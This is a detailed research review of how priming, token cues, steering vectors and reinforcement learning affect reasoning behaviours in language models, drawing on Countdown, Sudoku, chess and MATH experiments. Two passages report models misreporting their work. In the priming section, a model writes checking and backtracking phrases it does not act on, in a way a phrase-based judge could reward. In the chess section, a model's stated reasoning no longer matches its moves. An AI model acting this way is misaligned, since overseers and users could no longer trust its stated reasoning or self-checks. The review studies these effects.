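The best number of backtracks in the examples was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown and five or more for Sudoku, and this also held for two smaller models. Cai and colleagues conclude that examples for harder puzzles should include more backtracking. The exact numbers are uncertain because training was sometimes unstable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 28.9 per cent on Sudoku with five backtracks but zero with one or ten.

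The Countdown results close the gap in the earlier controls. The traces with no backtracks also show worked puzzles, and all of them are correct, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored only 38.9 per cent after priming with them, compared with 69.7 per cent after priming with traces that had one backtrack. It scored 47.9 per cent with no priming at all, so perfect solutions seem to have made it worse. This may be because a program that starts with the solution never has to search for it. A model that imitates such traces learns to commit to its first guess, and this one wrote only about 109 tokens per response, compared with about 796 after priming with one backtrack.

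The Sudoku results suggest that decomposition may help. Without priming, the model earned only the format reward. Priming with traces that contained no backtracks raised accuracy from zero to between 9.6 and 14.4 per cent in the three models. The printed priming trace works through the grid one cell at a time, naming each cell and listing its possible digits before filling it in. If the traces without backtracks follow the same pattern, they also divide the puzzle into parts. But they teach the model how to eliminate digits too, so the gain cannot all be credited to working cell by cell.

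### What makes a priming trace work

Cai and colleagues also found that wrong answers in the priming data do little harm. They primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown with either the correct or the failed attempts of a model already trained by reinforcement learning. The two versions finished with scores of 37.5 and 40.5 per cent.

This tolerance has a limit. When the researchers shuffled the traces so that each was paired with the wrong puzzle, reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing. One model trained this way wrote that its result was not correct and that it would go back to step 2. It then reached another number, wrote that this matched the problem, and gave a final answer unrelated to its working. It had learned the phrases used in verification and backtracking but was not checking anything, so priming evidently needs more than the right phrases. A judge that looks for such phrases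 could still have given the model full credit.

Most priming traces come from a stronger model, so their benefit might come from that model's knowledge. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by rearranging a model's own work. They sampled 64 attempts at each problem, had the model comment on each attempt, and kept only the comments in which it judged the attempt accurately. They then built each trace from several attempts and comments, always ending with a correct solution.

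Sprague and colleagues primed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six. The model scored 2.8 per cent after priming alone and 25.1 per cent after reinforcement learning, compared with 15.8 per cent after reinforcement learning without priming. A version primed on traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher before reinforcement learning, at 11.7 per cent, but lower after it, at 21.2 per cent. A primed model's score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will learn from reinforcement learning. They taught only retrying and checking, so their result does not extend to subgoals.

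*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compared priming a model with correct solutions written as dialogues between several characters and priming it with correct monologue solutions to the same problems. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B solved about 40 per cent of puzzles when primed with dialogues and about 18 per cent when primed with monologues. Characters who disagree have to question results and propose alternatives, so the dialogues may have helped because they contained verification and backtracking.

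### Tasks that depend more on subgoals

The Countdown puzzles that Gandhi and colleagues used need only two or three operations, so there is little to break into subgoals. The priming experiments on longer tasks described here do not isolate subgoal setting.

*Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of preparing small Qwen and Llama models for reinforcement learning. The tasks were synthetic school mathematics problems and puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. One method primed the models using Gandhi and colleagues' prompts. In the paper's own method, a stronger model studied the small model's mistakes, devised reasoning patterns that would avoid them, and wrote examples of each. The paper's method prepared the models better. This suggests that the four behaviours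 are not a complete list of what a model needs, but it does not show how much subgoal setting contributed to either method.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, studied models that answer questions by searching in several steps. They compared successful and failed searches and identified four behaviours: checking information against several sources, judging how reliable a source is, changing the search strategy and recovering from mistakes. Priming models with these behaviours before reinforcement learning raised scores, relative to reinforcement learning alone, by 37.2 per cent on three web-search tests and by 6.2 per cent on seven sets of questions that require combining several facts. As in Countdown, priming on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked about as well as priming on correct ones.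 Without priming, the models did not develop the behaviours during reinforcement learning.

A model has to break down many of these questions before it can search for anything, but subgoal setting is not among the four behaviours. The strong and weak models may both have set subgoals already, in which case this behaviour would not have distinguished success from failure.

*PersRM-R1* (2025) found something similar when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which of two responses better fits a person's writing style. Subgoal setting was the only one of Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours to appear after fine-tuning alone. The other three appeared during reinforcement learning. The paper's example of a subgoal is a plan to assess tone, then fluency, then personal relevance. Such a checklist requires no insight into the problem, and a model can easily learn it from examples. Subgoals of this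 kind may therefore be common before reinforcement learning, as numbered steps are.

### Teaching search to a model that cannot play chess

Adding a reasoning behaviour does not always help. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) tried to teach chess to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which originally gave legal moves only 8 per cent of the time. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of nine 15-million-token data mixtures, then trained each copy with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems.

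One mixture contained written-out searches, in which a program considered a move, followed the likely replies, dropped weak lines and compared the results in words. Another contained only positions and the best move in each, with no reasoning. A third gave the best sequence of four to six moves by the two sides, followed by an estimate of how much the position would change.

The researchers scored each legal move from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best, so a player choosing at random would average about 0.5. After reinforcement learning, the model first trained on written searches averaged 0.53, compared with 0.71 for the model first trained only on best moves and 0.63 for the one first trained on sequences.

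Written search probably failed here because the model did not know enough chess to search with. Qwen can already add and multiply, so for Countdown it needs only a demonstration of searching, but in chess it could not reliably tell which moves were legal. This agrees with Qu's view that training can combine skills only if the model already has them. The written searches also contained less information about chess per token. In a separate test, a small model learned to predict 71 per cent of their tokens with near certainty, mostly those in stock phrases, compared with 29 per cent of the tokens in the best-move data. The experiment therefore compared different amounts of chess knowledge as well as different ways of reasoning.

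Dionisopoulos and colleagues then scaled up the two best recipes, which also included a little of the other data. The best-move model played slightly better than the model trained on sequences, averaging 0.82 against 0.75, but its written reasoning no longer matched its moves. In one example, its reasoning discusses moving the king and the rooks, but it then plays a pawn. A language model rated its reasoning at 5.0 out of 10 before reinforcement learning and 2.2 after. The rating of the model trained on sequences barely changed, from 4.9 to 5.1. Both mixtures included some written reasoning, so the difference may come from the second model's practice in looking several moves ahead.

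They also counted reasoning behaviours, adding self-correction and tree search to the lists by Gandhi and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. After reinforcement learning, the weaker models used nearly all of these behaviours less, while the stronger models used some more and others less. If these behaviours were the main requirement for improvement in every domain, the models that improved most should have shown a clearer increase in them.

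### What priming can prove

Priming experiments show that the presence of a behaviour can change what training achieves. The evidence from Countdown is good because the researchers chose which behaviour to prime, kept the reinforcement learning the same and ruled out length as the explanation. The experiments do not show that reinforcement learning could never have produced the behaviour without priming.

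Llama's unprimed run was short, producing about 256,000 responses over 250 steps, with 256 puzzles per step and four responses to each puzzle. If a useful kind of backtracking appeared once in 50,000 responses, the whole run would contain about five examples, too few to have much effect. A run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million responses, would contain about 100 even if the behaviour became no more common during training.

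In the dialogue experiments, the unprimed base version of Qwen-2.5-3B learned more slowly than the version primed with dialogues, but it eventually reached the same accuracy. It also wrote more questions, answers and conflicting views as it improved. Llama may have needed priming more than Qwen did, or it may only have needed a longer training run.

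## What base models already do before reinforcement learning

If the elicited account is right, a base model should already set subgoals, check results and change its approach, either spontaneously or with a small intervention. Priming experiments train these behaviours into the model, so they provide little evidence of whether it already had them. Other researchers have studied base models without further training by sampling their responses, choosing the words that begin a response or adjusting the models' internal activity.

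### Reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base

DeepSeek-V3-Base is the most important base model to examine because it was the starting point for R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues compared the two models on 500 MATH questions and found that the base model already reflected on its work. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, it breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gives a correct formula. In another, it writes "Aha!" and suggests using an identity repeatedly to simplify one side of an equation. This suggestion is a plan stated before the work, so it would count as subgoal setting under a loose definition.

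They counted a response as reflective only if it contained one of 15 phrases, such as "recheck" or "think again", and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as reflective. Each method made mistakes on its own. The phrase search flagged "increase k and check again", which was just a step in a systematic search, and GPT-4o-mini labelled a response as reflective because the response tried 496 and then 492. The combined rule is strict about wording, but they applied it generously, counting a question if any of its eight responses was reflective. If 5 per cent of responses are reflective, about a third of questions will count.

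These results rule out the strongest version of the view that models learn to reflect during reinforcement learning, namely that R1-Zero's "aha moment" had no precursor in its base model. They do not show how often the base model set subgoals, because nobody counted them.

### Prompts that hide what a model can do

A base model's score depends heavily on the prompt. When given only a question, DeepSeek-V3-Base often continued it instead of answering, and R1-Zero's prompt helped it answer. The same prompt sharply lowered the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, when given only the question, but none with R1-Zero's prompt.

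The choice of prompt affects the measured gain from training. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 per cent on five tests with the bare question and 7.9 per cent with R1-Zero's prompt. Reinforcement learning brought it to about 40 per cent in both cases, given suitable training questions. A researcher who used R1-Zero's prompt throughout would report a gain of 32 points, of which about 25 only restored accuracy lost to the prompt. Any subgoals that reappeared with that accuracy would also look emergent.

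### Two tokens that match reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues, who replaced "okay" with "chicken" in Olmo 3's training text, first noticed that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers to MATH-500 began with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14 per cent of its wrong ones. They then tested whether a *token cue*, one or two fixed tokens at the start of a response, could improve the reasoning that followed.

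To find a cue, they listed the 20 openings the base model was most likely to write on 30 training problems. They sampled 16 continuations of each opening per problem and chose the opening whose continuations most often agreed with each other on the final answer. This method needs no answer key. The chosen cue was a full stop and blank line (one token) followed by "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen3-14B. Olmo's cue ranked eighth among the 500 openings they later tested against the correct answers.

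The table gives the accuracy of single attempts, in per cent. HumanEval is a programming test.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
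| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

Placing two tokens before the solution improved each model's performance on MATH-500 as much as reinforcement learning did. The tokens contain no instruction or example, so the base models must already have been able to write the solutions that followed.

The cue matches reinforcement learning less closely on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it gave Olmo only about half the improvement that reinforcement learning did. Qwen shows no such gap, but it was trained for only 300 updates on MATH problems, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. A longer run might have improved Qwen more than the cue did.

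Longer responses do not explain the effect. The cue raised Olmo's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but some other openings produced responses about twice that long and had lower accuracy than using no cue. Putting a randomly chosen token after the blank line also produced longer responses than "Okay" did, but accuracy was only between 33 and 47 per cent. The position of "Okay" also mattered. At the start of the first or second paragraph, it gave about 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 38 per cent without it in the same test. At the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth, it lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 per cent.

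### What training changed in the same models

To test whether reinforcement learning improves the models through the cue or in some unrelated way, Wang and colleagues trained both with GRPO. The probability that Olmo opened with its cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and Qwen's rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Given identical text, the base and trained models differed most in their next-token predictions at the first two positions and made similar predictions after that.

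The clearest test had one model begin the response and the other finish it:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base Olmo-3-7B | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with the opening. The second row slightly understates the trained model's performance, because the opening ran to two tokens past the first blank line and sometimes already contained a final answer. Roughly one base response in six starts with an answer line, and those responses were right about 14 per cent of the time. Leaving them out would raise the second row's figure from 43.7 per cent to about 49, still far below 75.

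After reinforcement learning, a larger model, Olmo-3-32B, solved 89.7 per cent of MATH-500 with the prompt used in training, but only 54.3 per cent with another ordinary prompt, not much better than the base model's 46.0 per cent with that prompt. Supplying the cue raised the trained model's score to 92.4 per cent. Training had evidently made the useful opening much more likely after the training prompt than after the other one.

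Wang and colleagues also produced the gain without reinforcement learning. They altered one weight matrix in the base model's last layer so that about 95 per cent of its responses began with the cue. Its accuracy then came close to that of the original model when supplied with the cue.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence that short GRPO runs on these models mostly elicit behaviour the base models already have. That behaviour was not rare before training, since the base Olmo-3-7B solved 94 per cent of MATH-500 without a cue when given 16 attempts at each problem. The experiments provide less evidence about long runs, in which training has time to change more than the first words of the model's responses.

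### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. To test whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The first was unaltered. In the second, "chicken" replaced "okay" everywhere. The third also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers. These are the retrained models' scores on MATH-500:

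| Mid-training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Okay" becomes "chicken" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| "Question:" also becomes "Okay," | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

When asked to factor an algebraic expression after the opening "Chicken", the first model made up a problem about chicken nuggets, while the second factored the expression and checked its work. The second model still used "chicken" to mean the bird or the food in ordinary sentences. All the scores are low because the models had only a tenth of the usual mid-training, but editing the full 100 billion tokens had the same effect, and the score with "Chicken" reached 76.9 per cent.

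"Okay" still improved accuracy in the second model, probably because it had already done so before mid-training. It stopped helping only in the third version, where it instead led the model to write an unrelated question and answer it.

Instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mid-training text. The model trained on this edited text scored 16.5 per cent with the prompt "Think duck duck goose", compared with 6.4 per cent for a model trained on the original text. With "Think step by step", the model trained on the edited text scored 14.9 per cent. Part of a prompt's influence therefore comes from the text it usually appears with, regardless of what its words mean.

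### Knowing when to use a behaviour

The opening of a response works like a single switch, but *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) looks at choices made throughout the response. Its method works on *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent a model's internal state at each token.

They first had a reasoning model write traces, averaged its activations over each sentence, and used a small network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. A language model then named the categories. They trained a *steering vector* for each category, which is a fixed list of numbers added to the base model's activations to make the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would. Finally, they built a hybrid in which the base model writes the response. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the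 program uses the reasoning model's activations to select a category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations.

The measure of success is the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes. On GSM8K, for example, the base Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5 per cent, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning scored 93.4, and the hybrid scored 90.7, closing 88 per cent of the gap. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning and three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average, with steering on only about 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For four models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the average was 11 per cent.

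Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning behaviours it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. Their controls support the idea that timing and the choice of behaviour both matter. In the two models they tested, the full method closed about 77 per cent of the gap, but picking categories at random closed only 20 to 28 per cent. Random vectors made the base model worse.

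The hybrids closed 76 per cent of the gap on average, but the larger models did less well on harder problems. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids built on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models closed only between 49 and 60 per cent. The remaining gap could reflect something that reinforcement learning taught, or something that a dozen vectors are too crude to express.

The method also gives the base model considerable help. The researchers trained the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next tokens, and the reasoning model runs alongside the hybrid and determines when to steer it. A vector is too small to contain the solution to a problem, but it may contain more than a cue to use what the base model had already learned. The poor result for imitation shows that the procedure doesn't succeed with every pair of models, though Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it might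 instead reflect a failure to find good vectors.

Their results also suggest that Wang and colleagues' single switch does not fully explain the behavior of every model. Steering continued throughout the response, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the same family as the base models in the successful hybrids, gained at most about 3 points from any cue Wang and colleagues tried. An opening may be enough only when the training data contains many traces that begin similarly.

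### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues found that even randomly assigned rewards improved reasoning in some models, a more extreme result that Wang and colleagues cite as evidence for the same view. A random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. In the earlier formula for GRPO, a habit would be equally common, on average, among answers marked "correct" and those marked "wrong", so the reward could not favour subgoals for helping. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to training that promoted behaviours already likely after pretraining.

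Some models, though not all, score higher even after training with random rewards. For those models, better scores after training are not enough to show that the reward taught anything. A run with random rewards would be a useful control, and only improvement beyond that run's would be evidence that checking answers made a difference. A correctness reward may still raise scores more than a random one does.

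### Whether cued responses set subgoals

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, which can rise without any change in how a model sets subgoals. Wang and colleagues came closest to counting subgoals, by searching responses to MATH-500 for certain phrases. The figures below are for Olmo-3-7B, and the last two rows use two other openings, with fewer samples.

| Response | Planning phrases | Checking phrases | Backtracking phrases | Accuracy |
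|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 65% | 50% | 48% | 42.2% |
| "Okay" | 99% | 98% | 100% | 77.9% |
| After RL | 97% | 94% | 99% | 75.0% |
| "To" | 76% | 5% | 0% | 56.7% |
| "Problem" | 82% | 16% | 6% | 6.3% |

The planning search matches "let's see" and "I need to". A typical cued response begins "Okay, let's see" and then restates the question as something the model needs to find, so it counts as planning before the model has named any intermediate target. The first three rows, in which the cue seems to bring out planning as fully as reinforcement learning does, may therefore overstate the cue's effect.

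A better indicator is the search for numbered steps and cases. Wang and colleagues include it in their totals but do not list it separately, so only a lower bound can be calculated. They ran seven searches and give the average number that matched per response, along with the individual rates for five. Subtracting those five rates from the average leaves the sum of the other two, one for steps and cases and one for phrases or boxes that announce the answer. For Qwen3-14B the sum is about 138 per cent without a cue, 163 with it and 162 after reinforcement learning. The answer search can match at most 100 per cent of responses, so numbered steps or cases appeared in at least 38, 63 and 62 per cent. These figures are consistent with the cue alone producing as much visible structure as training did.

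For Olmo-3-7B the sum rises from 75 to 107 with the cue and to 140 after reinforcement learning. At least 40 per cent of the trained model's responses must have contained numbered steps or cases, compared with at least 7 per cent of the cued responses. Training may have added structure here that the cue did not, but the extra matches could also be announced answers. A numbered step also need not be a subgoal, as the headings in Ring-Zero's traces showed.

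The other openings are better evidence of what subgoals contribute. After "To", the model writes an orderly, textbook-style solution, with phrases like "First, we need to find" and "Next, we substitute", and hardly ever checks it. Opening with "To" raised accuracy by about 15 points over no cue, while opening with "Okay" raised it by about 35. The "Okay" responses also contained far more checking and backtracking and were about four times as long, so the additional gain is hard to attribute to better subgoals.

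When its response starts with "Problem", the model often restates the task, gives a rationale and lists the steps. For one question it proposed to compute g(16), substitute the result into another function and simplify. The plan was sound, but the response ended before the model carried out any of it. The model's activations in such responses resembled those for mid-training documents labelled "meta-reasoning", which are probably the traces that Olmo 3's developers included to teach thinking skills. A base model can therefore learn to set subgoals from examples and still answer only 6 per cent of problems correctly when it starts this way.

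Venhoff and colleagues come closer to isolating subgoals because some of their categories describe subgoals. "Articulating Subtasks" covers sentences that say what the model needs to understand or work out next. "Subproblem Specification" is less convincing, since the sentence that activates it most strongly is the heading "Reptilian Excretory System (Terrestrial):". The recovery figures combine all the categories. Switching off only the subtask vectors and measuring the drop in accuracy would show how much of the recovered gain depends on decomposition.

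### Where the base models got these habits

When a base model already shows a behaviour, explaining its origin means looking at the training text. Besides the o4-mini traces mentioned earlier, Olmo 3's mid-training data includes traces from QwQ, another model trained with reinforcement learning. When Olmo continues "Okay" with "Wait, let me double-check", it may be repeating a habit that reinforcement learning first strengthened in another model. The elicited account would then be correct about Olmo's own training but would not explain how the habit arose.

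In Wang and colleagues' tests, "Okay" already improved Olmo's accuracy at the end of pretraining, before the model had seen the synthetic traces used in mid-training, so those traces are not the only source of the improvement. The advantage grew during mid-training. When the researchers raised the share of reasoning traces in the last 2 billion training tokens of a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, from 0.55 to 10 per cent, its score with "Okay" rose from 19.3 to 25.1 per cent. That is a modest gain from 18 times as many traces, although 2 billion tokens may be too few to show their full effect.

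Wang and colleagues found no opening that helped Llama-3.1-8B, an older model that lacks the right associations. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94 per cent of Llama's responses contained no answer that a program could extract. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 18.7 per cent of MATH-500, and every opening they tried lowered that score.

Further pretraining can change this. Liu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests:

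| Further pretraining | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| Mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Mathematical text, then problems with solutions | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The last version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest after it. It had been trained on many worked solutions, but with R1-Zero's prompt it almost never answered correctly. Gandhi and colleagues' Llama similarly gained from training on text rich in reasoning behaviours. Both results suggest that pretraining determines much of what reinforcement learning can bring out, even when the base model's score shows none of it.

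None of these experiments removed demonstrations of subgoal setting from the training text. Even the "chicken" edit left the reasoning in the traces intact. Testing whether Olmo needs those demonstrations would require leaving the traces out of the training text, repeating the same reinforcement learning, and checking whether the model still learned to set subgoals.

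## Whether training solves problems the base model cannot

A base model can solve many problems that it usually gets wrong if it is given a good opening. Another way to look for hidden ability is to let it attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training has only made existing solutions more likely. Training seems to have added new ability if the trained model solves problems that the base model never does.

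### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, an ordinary test will almost certainly miss the solution. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64 per cent.

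Researchers don't know p, the chance that a single answer is correct, so they estimate pass@k from a sample. They generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the n include at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible draws miss both correct answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent.

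A test score averages pass@k over many problems, so the model that leads at small k can trail at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1 per cent of attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the other. The trained model scores 45 per cent on pass@1 and the base model 1 per cent, but on pass@1,024 the base model scores nearly 100 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

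### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models that other groups had trained, including Zeng and colleagues' Qwen and Llama models, with the base models they started from. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the base Qwen-2.5-32B led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem.

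They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others (all figures in per cent):

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
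| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the loss on new problems came after step 150, when pass@1 on those problems had nearly stopped rising. By then, training was mainly making the model more reliable on the 2,000 training problems.

The base Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Zeng and colleagues' trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model. They cite two AIME problems on which the base model gave the trained model's responses a perplexity as low as that of its own more typical responses. But perplexity averages over every token, so a few unlikely choices barely affect it. If six tokens in a 1,000-token response have a probability of 10 per cent instead of near certainty, the perplexity rises by only 1.4 per cent, but the whole response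 becomes a million times less likely.

### Right answers by luck

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right about once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,024 attempts per problem (k = 1,024), it would get at least one correct answer on about 64 per cent of problems. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that scores at large k are misleading for this reason. It proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a set share of the model's answers are correct. A threshold of 10 per cent would exclude lucky guesses, but it would also exclude rare sound solutions, which the sampling test is meant to find.

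*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) keeps pass@k but has a language model check the reasoning as well as the answer. The base Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version when only answers counted, but the check showed that flawed solutions had inflated the base model's score. Training also makes a model's final answers less varied, so it has fewer chances to be right by luck. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of this trained model's answers at 0.61, down from 1.61 before training.

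Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six.

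Even a careful reader can miss that a correct answer was reached by luck, though. One response they print as correct answers a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 (the sum is 2,024) and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 (the sum is 905). The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because base models also caught up on programming problems, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

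### Longer training and a different base model

The best-known contrary claim comes from ProRL, an Nvidia project that ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues' summary, prolonged training can let a model solve problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling. To keep the model exploring, ProRL penalises it for drifting from a reference copy and periodically resets that copy. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so ProRL was not zero RL.

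Wu and colleagues tested two released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. Results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded in 96 per cent of single attempts and the starting model in 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the first version scored 28 per cent with one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts the first version scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three tasks, including Arc-1D and a graph-colouring task with 20 vertices, the first version stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts they plotted.

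Some of the gains and losses will be due to chance. If both models solve a question with probability 0.001, then in 1,024 attempts each there is a 23 per cent chance that only the starting model succeeds and a 23 per cent chance that only the trained one does. Chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain why there were more than three times as many losses. The tasks on which ProRL kept its lead are better evidence of new ability than the 48 gains.

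Zeng and colleagues' result for Mistral-Small-24B is harder to reconcile with the sampling test of Qwen and Llama. The trained model's pass@1 eventually exceeded the base model's pass@8. Zeng and colleagues also report that its pass@k was 13 to 30 points higher than the base model's at every k they tried up to 128, averaged over AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American competition. They conclude that training improved the model's basic reasoning ability and did more than reorder its most likely answers.

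Part of the gap may arise because the base Mistral model sometimes failed to attempt a problem, so it made fewer real attempts in the same number of samples. The base model might also have caught up at a larger k. Yue and colleagues tested k up to 1,024 on AIME but did not include Mistral.

### Discovery and sharpening

Both sides may be right about different stages of training. Tang and colleagues found that during the early training of Ring-Zero, their trillion-parameter model, pass@1,024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the first phase *discovery*, in which the model begins to solve new problems, and the second *sharpening*, in which it solves the same problems more reliably.

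They use "discovery" to mean unlocking patterns that had lain dormant since pretraining, and they describe pretrained knowledge as a rigid upper bound on what zero RL can achieve. Their discovery phase is therefore closer to eliciting existing abilities than its name suggests. The early rise in pass@1,024 could also have simpler causes. The base model rarely wrote out its steps, and the reward taught it to put its answers in the required format and then stop. The later levelling off doesn't prove that discovery has ended, because pass@1,024 has little room to rise once few test problems remain unsolved.

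Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that a model's range shrinks first and expands later. In their analysis, the expected change in a choice's probability is proportional to how often the model already makes that choice. Suppose a model uses method A in half of its attempts, with 60 per cent success. It uses method C in nearly all the rest, with 10 per cent success, and method B in only 1 per cent of attempts, with 90 per cent success. Training first replaces C with A, because A is common and better than average. B is better still, but the model tries it too rarely for it to gain much. Once C has gone, average success is about 60 per cent, so A is no longer better than average, and each use of B shifts probability from A to B. This second stage happens only if B has not meanwhile become too rare to be sampled.

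The order probably depends on the starting model. Ring-Zero began with a model that did not yet have a consistent way of reasoning in steps, whereas this analysis assumes that a fairly good method is already common.

### Results from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why ordinary training raises pass@k so little at large k. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise it, but can make the model's solutions less varied. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on two other tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6.

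During the same run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it stopped solving a larger number of others, so the gains didn't show in the average. When training instead used only problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO compares the answers to a problem with one another, so the model learns nothing from it when all eight are wrong. This version instead gives every wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model learns only to avoid its usual mistakes.

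The method built on this idea raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3 per cent to 63.3 per cent, a gain of three problems out of 30 on a test whose answers can be guessed. On the other three tests, its score was within 0.4 points of the base model's. The evidence that this method widens a model's range is therefore weaker than the evidence that prolonged practice on solved problems narrows it.

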